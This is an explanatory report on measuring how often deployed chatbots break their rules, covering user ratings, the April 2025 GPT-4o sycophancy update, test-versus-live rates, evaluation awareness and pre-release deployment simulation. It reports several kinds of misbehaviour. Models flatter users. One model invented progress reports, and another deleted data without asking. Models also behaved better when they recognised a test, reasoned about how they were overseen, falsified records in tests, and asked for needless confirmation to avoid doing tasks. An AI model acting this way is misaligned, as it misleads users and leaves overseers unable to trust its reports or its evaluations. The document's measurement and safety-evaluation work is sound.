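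Newer methods are designed to preserve more of the relationships between attributes. *SHIP* (2026) notes that earlier differentially private tools mostly publish each attribute separately. This seriously limits their use for measuring violations. If 50 of every 100,000 conversations concern suicide and 100 contain a bad answer, the developer still can't tell how many of the 50 went badly. Calculating that rate requires a count of conversations with both attributes. If the developer chooses the combination in advance, it can protect that count with the same small amount of noise as any other, but the noise is larger relative to the count when fewer conversations have both attributes.

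## What user ratings, reports and reactions can and cannot show

The tools in the previous section keep analysts from reading conversations, but users read most of the responses they receive, and some react. They send explicit signals by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, reporting a response or complaining to the company. They also send implicit signals, without meaning to, by rephrasing a request, sounding frustrated, becoming more upset or leaving. Developers can collect both kinds cheaply. However, the users who react are not a random sample, and they react to what displeases them, which may or may not be a violation.

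### How often users react

Users rarely click the rating buttons. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used an AI assistant in Google's internal programming environment over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and 2% of conversations contained a rating. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, report feedback rates of 0.5% to 5% for deployed systems. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users leave such feedback, and earlier evidence that frequent requests for it can make users less satisfied.

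Implicit signals are more common than ratings. Nam and colleagues had a language model label the tone of every message that followed an answer. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive, together 13 times the share with a rating. The labels matched human judgement in 75% of the cases the researchers checked. The model often labelled pasted error messages as angry, so the researchers added a step that separated them from the user's own words.

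A third of the conversations had only one user message, so they could not contain this kind of reaction. A developer who gave up after one bad answer looks the same in the logs as one who got what they needed. Whether developers come back later adds little information. The correlation between a developer's average tone in one month and their return in the next was 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2% of the variation in return.

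The frequency of implicit feedback depends heavily on how it is defined. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used hand labels for 109 public conversations and counted a message as negative feedback if the user rephrased a request, pointed out an error or asked for something that was missing. Under this definition, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, and little of it was positive. A request to label the y-axis of a chart counts as negative feedback, although the unlabelled chart broke no rule. GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged had none.

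### Why reports can rise while violations fall

The number of reports a developer should expect is

expected reports = violations × chance that a user reports a violation + false reports

This has the same form as the equation for a judge's measured rate, with the chance of a report in place of the judge's sensitivity. A developer can keep a judge unchanged between measurements but can't control how readily users report violations.

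Reports can rise while violations fall, because the number of reports also depends on how likely users are to report. Suppose a model commits 10,000 violations in March. Users report 1% of them and also send 400 false reports, for a total of 500. In April the developer fixes a fault and violations fall to 6,000, but news coverage of the fault makes users twice as likely to report anything. They now report 120 violations and send 800 false reports, for a total of 920. Reports have risen by 84% while violations have fallen by 40%. Checking every report and discarding the false ones would not solve this, because confirmed reports still rise from 100 to 120.

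Pinterest estimates prevalence from random samples and also receives user reports, so it can compare the two directly. Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed reports, though they give no coefficient. They note that people under-report many harms, that some users don't report content they were looking for, and that rare categories produce too few reports to track.

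Reports are probably even less informative for chatbots than for public posts. If each viewer has a 0.1% chance of reporting a bad post, a post with 1,000 viewers has a 63% chance of at least one report. A chatbot's response usually has only one reader, so at the same rate a bad response has a 0.1% chance of being reported. That reader may also have asked for the forbidden content, in which case they have no reason to report it.

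### Correcting for who responds

Ratings seem easier to correct than reports because satisfied users can also leave one. If every rating is honest, the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied users are related to the ratings by

satisfied / dissatisfied = (thumbs up / thumbs down) × (response rate of dissatisfied users / response rate of satisfied users)

Suppose 100,000 responses receive 500 thumbs up and 1,000 thumbs down, so that a third of the ratings are positive. If dissatisfied users are twice as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating, half of all responses were satisfactory. If they are ten times as likely, 83% were. Both explanations fit the ratings, and collecting more ratings would not show which is correct.

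In practice, the share of positive ratings can be far below the share of satisfactory responses. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system where 34% of the ratings were positive but the corrected estimate of satisfactory responses was 83%. To test their correction, they took a public dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, treated 62.5% of them as satisfactory, and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating when the answer was bad. The simple average of the ratings was 26%. Reweighting the ratings so that each topic counted in proportion to its traffic raised the estimate to only 38%, because dissatisfied users were still over-represented within each topic.

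Their best model came closer, at 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. It relied on outside assumptions that satisfied users rate about 7% of answers and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as many. The simulation also used an average response rate of 7%, so the test favoured the model. When simulated users were no more likely to rate bad answers than good ones, the model was off by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the simple average.

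A feedback dashboard shows the ratio of thumbs down to thumbs up, which depends on the quality of the answers as well as on who responds. An operator therefore cannot read the response rates off it, although Morandi and Viswanathan suggest otherwise. To find those rates, an analyst needs independent labels on a random sample, and could use the same labels to estimate quality without the ratings. In any case, an interval 34 points wide is of no use for estimating the rate of a violation that occurs once in 1,000 turns.

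### Violations that users like

Even a perfect correction would recover only the share of users who were satisfied. That share is informative about violations only to the extent that users dislike them, and Sharma and colleagues found evidence that users sometimes don't. Besides their random sample of Claude conversations, they analysed 563,612 that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were thumbs up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, whether through distorted beliefs, distorted value judgements or distorted actions. This pattern was consistent across subjects.

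Ratings were well below average when the conversation contained signs that users had actually acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. This is partly true by definition, since one of the signs was an expression of regret. But ratings were above average when there were signs that users had adopted false beliefs.

These results are limited because each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Users also choose which conversations to rate, and Anthropic expects them to pick unusually good or bad ones. Still, if users found such responses clearly objectionable, their ratings should have been lower.

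This is a serious problem for an analyst who searches for violations among thumbs-down conversations. Suppose users give a thumbs down to 15% of rated disempowering conversations (an invented figure), compared with 20% of all rated conversations. Disempowering conversations would then be a quarter less common among thumbs-down conversations than among all rated ones, and the analyst would do better to pick rated conversations at random.

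In public conversations, Liu, Zhang and Choi similarly found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read examples, they saw users praising models for not refusing improper requests, sometimes to encourage further harmful answers. A user may therefore give a thumbs up because they succeeded in getting the model to break a rule.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

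User approval can be misleading, as OpenAI learned when it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with reward signals, which are scores that make higher-rated kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

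Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. The users seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests also gave good results, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

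The user trial was a weak check on this update because a model trained partly to earn thumbs up is likely to earn more of them in a trial, whether its answers have become better or just more flattering. An independent check would have needed a measure not used in training, such as a judge applying the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It doesn't say how much the user feedback contributed compared with the other signals. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

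OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. It also planned to give expert testers more weight and add an optional early testing phase. A few days earlier, in a shorter statement called *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that that shift would help with advice people come to regret, but less with false beliefs, because people who hold them may stay satisfied.

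### Searching for conversations that go badly

User reactions are more useful as a reason to examine a conversation than as a judgement of whether the model broke a rule. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI used them this way in ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data. Reasoning models, which did not need to be told which failures to expect, searched for conversations in which the user's mood worsened. They then checked whether something ChatGPT did wrong might have caused the change, quoted the evidence and grouped the cases by theme.

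One user felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake, relying on outdated sources, and repeated its answer each time the user questioned it. Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and then invented progress reports. A third asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and the code ChatGPT wrote deleted entire rows without asking or making a backup.

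In the Excel case, the user's complaint that all the data had gone revealed the mistake. A judge that reads only up to the model's answer would not see that complaint, so reactions can help to label a response as well as to find it. Other cases were found more by luck. In one, ChatGPT had polished a message that asked someone for a gift card and resembled a romance scam. The judge flagged the conversation because the message described its sender as distressed, although the user may not have been upset. Sheahan thinks the user probably breached OpenAI's usage policy, but that the model did not necessarily violate the Model Spec.

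Stronger models were better judges when OpenAI tested o1, o3 and GPT-5 on a mixture of real conversations and ones that testers had written to provoke failures. GPT-5 had the highest F1 score, which combines the share of problems found with the share of flags that are correct, and o1 had the lowest. GPT-5's severity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 7, were also closest to those of human experts.

The test set deliberately contained a higher proportion of problems than live traffic does, so in live traffic a larger share of the flags would be false alarms and the F1 scores would be lower. Someone still has to check the flagged cases, especially since a judge that looks for the cause of a user's distress may attribute it to the model too often.

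### What a doubling is worth

Sheahan reports that conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of conversations show this signal, and that violations occur in 2% of those and 1% of the rest. An analyst who examines 1,000 conversations with the signal will find about 20 violations instead of 10. This meaningfully reduces the work of looking for new kinds of failure, and users' reactions make some failures easier to understand.

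But the conversations with the signal contain only 9.5% of all violations, because there are so few of them. The rate among them also says little about the overall rate unless the analyst knows how they compare with the rest:

overall rate = rate with the signal × [*s* + (1 − *s*)/*R*]

Here *s* is the share of conversations with the signal, and *R* is how many times as likely those conversations are to contain a violation as conversations without it. With *s* at 5% and a rate of 2% among conversations with the signal, the overall rate is 2% if *R* is 1, about 1.05% if *R* is 2, and about 0.6% if *R* is 4. Estimating *R* requires labelling conversations without the signal. Researchers can't assume that an old value holds for a new model, because a model whose mistakes are harder to notice, or that flatters users more, will upset fewer of the people it fails. Sheahan gives neither the overall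 violation rate nor the share of conversations with the signal, so readers can't calculate one from the other.

A simple random sample would serve almost as well as one stratified by this signal, because in this example even the best division of labels between the two groups would reduce the number needed by less than 1%. Stratification helped much more in the earlier two-group example because flagged conversations there were 500 times as likely to contain a violation, while here the difference is only twofold.

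### Which signal suits which job

Reports can show that something has changed even though they can't measure a rate. Suppose a developer normally receives 500 reports a day, of which 100 are correct. Random variation alone would give the total a standard deviation of about 22, so if correct reports doubled to 200, the new total of 600 would stand out clearly. Real counts vary more than this, and somebody must read the reports to find out whether the model, the users or the news has changed.

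A lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose users notice and report only one in 10,000 invented sources. If the number of invented sources rises from 10,000 to 100,000 a day, the developer will receive about nine more reports a day, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation.

| Signal | Finding new failures | Raising an alarm | Estimating a violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
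| Reports and thumbs down | Useful for failures that users notice and dislike | Useful for sudden, visible changes | Unsuitable, because the chance of a response is unknown and changes |
| Thumbs up | Useful mainly for finding flattery and improper requests that the model granted | Unreliable, since a rise may mean more flattery | Unsuitable |
| Rephrasing and frustration | Useful, though many cases are merely unhelpful answers | Possible if the classifier stays the same | Only with a sample of conversations without the signal |
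| Worsening mood | Useful, including for failures nobody has defined | Possible if the judge stays the same | Only with a sample of conversations without the signal |
| Leaving | Poor, because the user gives no reason | Slow and ambiguous | Unsuitable |

Confirmed user reports set a minimum for the violation rate. If reviewers confirm 120 reported violations among 10 million turns, the rate over that period was at least 1.2 per 100,000 turns, no matter how few users reported violations. If a developer's judge gives a lower rate for the same turns and the same rule, the judge is missing violations.

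## Comparing rates: tests against live use, and one period against another

Developers usually want to compare a live violation rate with pre-release test scores, or with the live rate from a few months earlier. Test scores and live rates come from different sets of conversations. Two live rates can also differ because the users, the judge or the surrounding product changed while the model stayed the same.

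### Hard prompts against ordinary traffic

Williams and colleagues list failure rates on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, the set built from earlier models' bad responses, beside live rates for the same categories. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the last column gives the test rate divided by the live rate.

| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Live violations per 100,000 turns | Test rate ÷ live rate |
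|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | about 180 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | about 280 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | about 350 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 | 0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 11.4 | 0 |

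On the test, GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often on violence as on sexual content, but in live traffic, violations involving sexual content were eight times as common as those involving violence. The ratio between a subject's test and live rates depends on how often users raise the subject and how much harder the test prompts are than ordinary ones about it, neither of which the test measures.

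OpenAI also runs these tests without the safeguards of the live product, which include standing instructions, filters and sometimes a router that chooses between models. In 2025, for example, OpenAI began routing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Routing the hardest conversations away from a model lowers its live rate without changing its test score.

Williams and colleagues also tried converting test rates to live rates separately for each category. They fitted a line, on logarithmic scales, to the rates of three earlier models, which are very few points for fitting a line. For GPT-5.4, the predictions were close for violence (12.1 per 100,000 predicted, 13.7 observed) and self-harm (4.5 predicted, 3.7 observed). The prediction for sexual content was only half the observed rate. For non-violent wrongdoing, where the test score had dropped to zero, the predicted rate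 was 0.7 and the observed rate was 11.4.

A simpler use of the test is to predict only whether a live rate will rise or fall. Williams and colleagues checked this for nine categories across three successive changes of model. The test gave the right direction in 16 of 27 cases, and in 7 of the 13 where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Each count includes three misses for extremism, where the test score stayed at zero and so gave no direction. Without those, the test was right in 16 of 24 cases, and in 7 of the 10 with larger changes. Coin flips would get at least 16 of 24 right about 8% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the test predicts direction.

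Some misses were serious. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, failures on sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the test, while the live rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. Others mean little, such as in the violence category, where the test predicted a fall and the live rate went from 11.3 to 11.4. The test scores tended to move together. All eight categories other than extremism got worse from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and all eight improved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, while live rates moved in both directions each time. One explanation is that the test mainly measures how firmly a model refuses difficult requests in general, so it is a weaker guide to how the model handles ordinary requests on each subject.

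### The October 2025 mental-health figures

OpenAI published several kinds of figures about an update to GPT-5 that it deployed on 3 October 2025. The third column below is calculated from the scores in the second.

| Area | Compliance on hard test conversations | Implied fall in test failures | Fall in poor responses in live traffic | Fall in undesired responses, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
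| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 27% → 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% → 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

The test scores come from more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations in each area. The live figures are changes relative to the August version of GPT-5, so a 65% fall could be a drop from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, on 507 to 677 responses per area, so their percentages have a different starting point from those in the other two columns.

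The large gains on the test partly reflect how OpenAI built it. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance used cases that existing models did not handle well. Such a test makes the older model look worse than a neutral test would. As an extreme example, if two models each fail on 1% of all prompts, but on different ones, a test made only of the prompts the older model fails would give it 0% and the newer model 100%, although neither is better overall.

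The live reductions avoid that problem but have others. OpenAI attributes the self-harm reduction partly to additional safeguards, so the improved model can't account for all of it. OpenAI also gives no confidence intervals or judge error rates for any of the three reductions. If the judge produced the same number of false alarms in both periods, the true reductions were larger than the measured ones. The figures still support a substantial improvement in all three areas.

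### Whether a model can tell a test from real use

A model may also behave differently on a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A detector, a separate run of GPT-5.2, classified each finished conversation as real use or a test. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended. Another looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone might grade, reward or oversee the answer.

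They applied these measures to live traffic, to traditional tests, and to simulated conversations in which GPT-5.2 wrote a new answer to a real user's message.

| Measure | Live conversations | Simulated conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies as a test | 5.38% | Within a factor of 2.6 of live | 98.9–100% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of live | 0.84–76.0% |
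| Stated awareness of an alignment test | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of live | 1.20–26.8% on alignment tests, none found on capability tests |

The detector seemed to rely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In many of the live conversations it misclassified, users were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

The first row shows what GPT-5.2 can detect when asked, which may be more than it detects while answering. The other two rows cover only what it writes in its reasoning. The traditional tests did not include the Challenging Prompts, which are real messages and may look less artificial. Better behaviour under test would lower the test failure rates, so it can't explain why the rates on those prompts are so much higher than in live traffic.

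Manual checks give a lower rate of metagaming in live use. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of ChatGPT turns and about 0.01% of internal Codex conversations. The two rates are not comparable because the models differed.

Newer models are better at spotting tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 conversations as tests or real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's range, the newest model scored highest.

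Li and colleagues also found that these scores depend on which model wrote the responses. Every judge rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, and the writing model explained about 11% of the variation in scores. The effect remained after the judging model had rewritten up to nine messages at the end of a conversation. Williams and colleagues' comparison largely avoids this problem because GPT-5.2 wrote the responses in all three conditions, but a simulation that starts from another model's conversations would still have it.

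A model can state less often that it is being tested even as it gets better at detecting tests. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK's AI Security Institute found in tests that Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. In live ChatGPT traffic, the rate of such statements fell from 10.3 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 2.2 with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may have suspected a test less often, or may only have written its suspicion down less often.

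Anthropic has therefore also looked for test awareness in models' internal activity. It found signs of awareness that it could connect to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and in 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how large the effect on behaviour was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

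### Whether awareness changes behaviour

If a model mentions that it may be in a test and then behaves well, that awareness may not have influenced its behaviour. The scenarios that look most like tests may also be the ones where the right action is most obvious. To find out whether awareness of testing affects behaviour, researchers add or remove it and see whether the behaviour changes.

Several of these experiments found an effect. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes two of them. Apollo Research and OpenAI removed awareness of the test from a model's reasoning, and Anthropic suppressed the related internal activity in one of its models. Misbehaviour increased in both cases. In November 2026, peralice described a similar effect in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. When a coding task included one added sentence saying that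 the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

Other studies found weaker or opposite effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' saying they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the size and direction of the effect differed between models.

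Part of the disagreement may come from treating all awareness of being tested as the same. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied how the open model Qwen3-32B responded to risky requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the request as a test of instruction-following than when it described a test of its boundaries. They then inserted such statements into reasoning that contained none, and 10 of 11 insertions changed compliance in the expected direction. Awareness can therefore make a test result look too good or too bad, depending on what the model thinks is being tested.

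Training makes the evidence harder to interpret. In one test that pushed OpenAI's o3 model to falsify records, metagaming (reasoning about oversight) fell from 54.9% at an earlier stage of training to 2.7% at release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or had only stopped writing that reasoning down.

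These experiments don't provide a general correction for awareness, but an analyst can calculate a limit on how much stated awareness lowers the measured failure rate. Suppose a model states its awareness in 26.8% of test runs, behaves perfectly in those runs only because of that awareness, and would otherwise fail equally often in all runs. Its failure rate without awareness would then be 1.37 times the measured rate, so a measured rate of 10% would become about 13.7%.

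Unstated awareness of being tested has no such limit. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs so often stated that it was being tested.

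### When the mix of conversations changes

Live rates largely avoid the problem of awareness, but they change whenever people use the model for different things. Take a model that breaks a rule in 0.5% of conversations about software and 8% of those about relationships. If 90% of conversations are about software and 10% about relationships, the overall rate is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.25%

If the mix moves to 85% and 15%, the overall rate rises by 30% to 1.63%, even though the model hasn't changed.

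Epidemiologists have the same problem when they compare death rates in a young population and an old one. Their solution, direct standardisation, applies one fixed mix to both periods:

standardised rate = Σ(*W* × *r*)

The sum is over domains, where *W* is a domain's share of conversations in a chosen reference period and *r* is its violation rate in the period under study. The standardised rate in the example is 1.25% in both periods when the original 90/10 mix is the reference.

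Standardisation can reverse a conclusion. If a new model cuts both rates by a tenth, to 0.45% and 7.2%, while the mix moves to 85/15, the raw rate rises from 1.25% to 1.46% but the standardised rate falls to 1.13%. The raw rate correctly shows that a larger share of conversations now goes wrong, while the standardised rate shows that the model has improved.

The formula adjusts only for differences in how conversations are spread across the domains an analyst has defined. If conversations about relationships become more distressing on average, the rate within that domain may rise even if the model has not changed. A use that did not exist in the reference period gets no weight. Analysts should also avoid standardising for anything the model itself affects, such as conversation length. If a new model draws people into longer conversations and fails more often late in them, holding length fixed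 would hide part of the harm it causes.

### Changes within one release

Violation rates can vary a lot while the same model remains in service. Williams and colleagues compared the variation in weekly rates within each deployment of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with the changes between successive models. For the median category, the variation within a deployment was larger than the change between models. Above the 75th percentile, the change between models was larger, so the largest shifts tended to come with a new model.

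OpenAI updated the standing instructions and made other adjustments during these periods, so "the same model" is a loose description. Chance also accounts for some of the variation. The GPT-5 sample had about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. At the measured self-harm rate of 5.6 per 100,000 turns, an average week would contain less than one case, and a single case would move the weekly rate from zero to 7 per 100,000. A developer that compares the last week of one model with the first week of the next could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the release.

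Longer trends can be hard to explain. In Sharma and colleagues' set of rated conversations from Anthropic, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The riskiest subjects became more common, but rates also rose within those subjects, so a change in the mix of subjects can't be the whole explanation.

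The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025. But it happened over several months, and a change caused only by the new models should have been more abrupt. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

Better models could even have caused part of the rise by giving users less reason to complain about basic errors. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential, and 300 others are complaints about simple mistakes. If the complaints fall by half, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 3% to 3.5%, although the number stays at 30. Standardising by subject would not remove this effect, because it comes from who chooses to leave a rating. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any single cause.

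### The smallest change a sample can detect

Before interpreting a change, an analyst should know how large it would have to be for the sample to reveal it. The minimum detectable change is usually the smallest true change that a comparison would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. For a rare violation and two random samples of equal size, it is approximately

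minimum detectable change, as a share of the rate = 2.8 × √(2/*K*)

where *K* is the number of violations expected in each sample. In a sample of 700,000 turns, GPT-5.4's fabricated facts give a *K* of 2,256, so a change of about 8% would be detectable. Its self-harm violations give a *K* of only 26, and the rate would have to change by nearly 80%. Detecting a 10% change in self-harm violations would take about 42 million turns from each period.

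In one of OpenAI's comparisons, the measured self-harm rate fell from 5.0 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 3.7 with GPT-5.4. The first figure is based on only about 10 cases, so a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

Pinterest calculates the same quantity for its daily estimates of how many views go to rule-breaking posts. Averaging over a week reduces the noise, and Dobi and colleagues show that comparing two weeks can detect a change of about 0.76 times the half-width of a daily 95% interval. If the daily interval is plus or minus 20% of the rate, the detectable change is about 15% of the rate. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5%.

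These figures assume that errors on different days are independent. In practice, a news story or a change in the judge affects several days in a row. If the correlation between days is *ρ*₁ at a distance of one day, *ρ*₂ at two days and so on, the variance of the weekly average is multiplied by

1 + 2 × Σ(1 − *l*/7) × *ρ*ₗ

with *l* running from 1 to 6. If the correlation is 0.5 for neighbouring days and halves with each further day, the detectable change in the example rises from 15% to about 24%. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat the simple formula as a best case and check it against past fluctuations. In many of Pinterest's policy areas, changes in subject matter and in how the judge interprets borderline cases cause more daily variation than sampling does. More labels would not help with either.

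### Relabelling old conversations

A developer that changes its judge or rules can relabel old conversations only if it has kept them. Pinterest stores each day's sampled posts, weights and labels, along with the versions of the prompt, policy and model it used.

Suppose an old judge gave a violation rate of 0.10% in January and a new judge gives 0.14% in June, an apparent rise of 40%. If the new judge gives 0.15% on January's stored conversations, the rate has fallen slightly by the new standard. Similarly, when a rule changes, scoring the stored conversations under both the old and new wording separates a change in the model's behaviour from a change in what counts as a violation.

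If the developer has deleted the January conversations, it can still run the old judge on the June ones. A result of 0.09% would again suggest a slight fall, this time by the old standard. But the developer can't safely multiply January's rate by the ratio of the two judges' June results, because false alarms do not rise and fall in proportion to violations.

Relabelling old conversations requires keeping them, which conflicts with the privacy rules that limit how long developers can do so. For their historical analysis, Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had chosen to rate, because Anthropic keeps those for longer than ordinary ones. This let them apply one classifier to the whole period, but only to the rated conversations.

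## Replaying real conversations with a model before its release

A live violation rate measures how often users get responses that break a rule, but a developer can measure it only after release. Deployment simulation is a way to estimate it earlier. The developer takes real conversations that people had with an existing model and has a candidate model, one it is considering for release, write the next response. If the conversations are a random sample of live traffic, the developer can use the share of new responses that break a rule as a forecast of the live rate, without converting it from a test score.

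OpenAI used a forerunner of this method in its August 2025 GPT-5 system card to measure deception on conversations resembling ChatGPT's live traffic. A December 2025 post set out the categories of misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI has since refined. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues tested the full method by comparing its forecasts with rates in live traffic.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

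The developer first draws user messages at random from recent live traffic. For each one, it keeps a conversation prefix, which is everything in the conversation up to and including that message. Suppose someone asked for a stew recipe, got one, and then asked how long the leftovers would keep. The prefix ending at the second question contains both questions and the old model's recipe.

The candidate model then answers the last message, with instructions and tools as close as possible to those of the live product. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet, and the developer adds any new kinds to its list of categories. The developer then freezes a judge prompt for each category and has the judges count violations, and the resulting rates are the forecasts. After the release, the same judges label a sample of the new model's live traffic,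 and the developer compares the rates in that sample with the forecasts.

Even with frozen judges, an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the measurement is accurate. If a judge misses half of all violations, it will do so both before and after the release, so the forecast can match the measured live rate exactly even though both are half the true rate.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out that a larger replay covers more situations without anyone writing new tests, so the method scales more easily than a fixed test set. But OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

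### How the GPT-5.4 forecasts were registered and scored

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories in their 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Eleven concern disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional reliance. The other nine are mostly misaligned behaviours, such as inventing tool results or asking for needless confirmation to avoid doing a task.

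The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered their work, which means that they recorded their forecasts, hypotheses and statistical tests before looking at the outcomes. They made three predictions:

1. The simulation would forecast rates better than simply assuming that GPT-5.2's live rates would continue.
2. It would also do better than estimates based on Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of difficult test conversations.
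3. No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur above the audit's detection threshold of about 0.003% of turns.

To score a forecast *p*, they used its binomial negative log-likelihood per turn:

loss = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

Here *K* is the number of violations the judge found in *N* live turns. The loss is higher when the live count is less likely under the forecast. On average, it is lowest when the forecast equals the true rate.

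For rare violations, a wrong forecast adds about *a* ln(*a*/*p*) − *a* + *p* to the loss, where *a* is the live rate and *p* is the forecast rate. The amount therefore depends on how common the violation is as well as how far off the forecast was. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 2.5 times too low for fabricated facts and 3.5 times too low for extremism. The error for fabricated facts added about 40 times as much to the loss, because they were 70 times as common.

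This weighting is a reason to also look at multiplicative error, the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both have an error of 1.5×. The measure gives rare and common categories equal weight, which suits a developer who cares more about extremism than about needless confirmations. Williams and colleagues use it for most of their descriptive results but not for their hypothesis tests.

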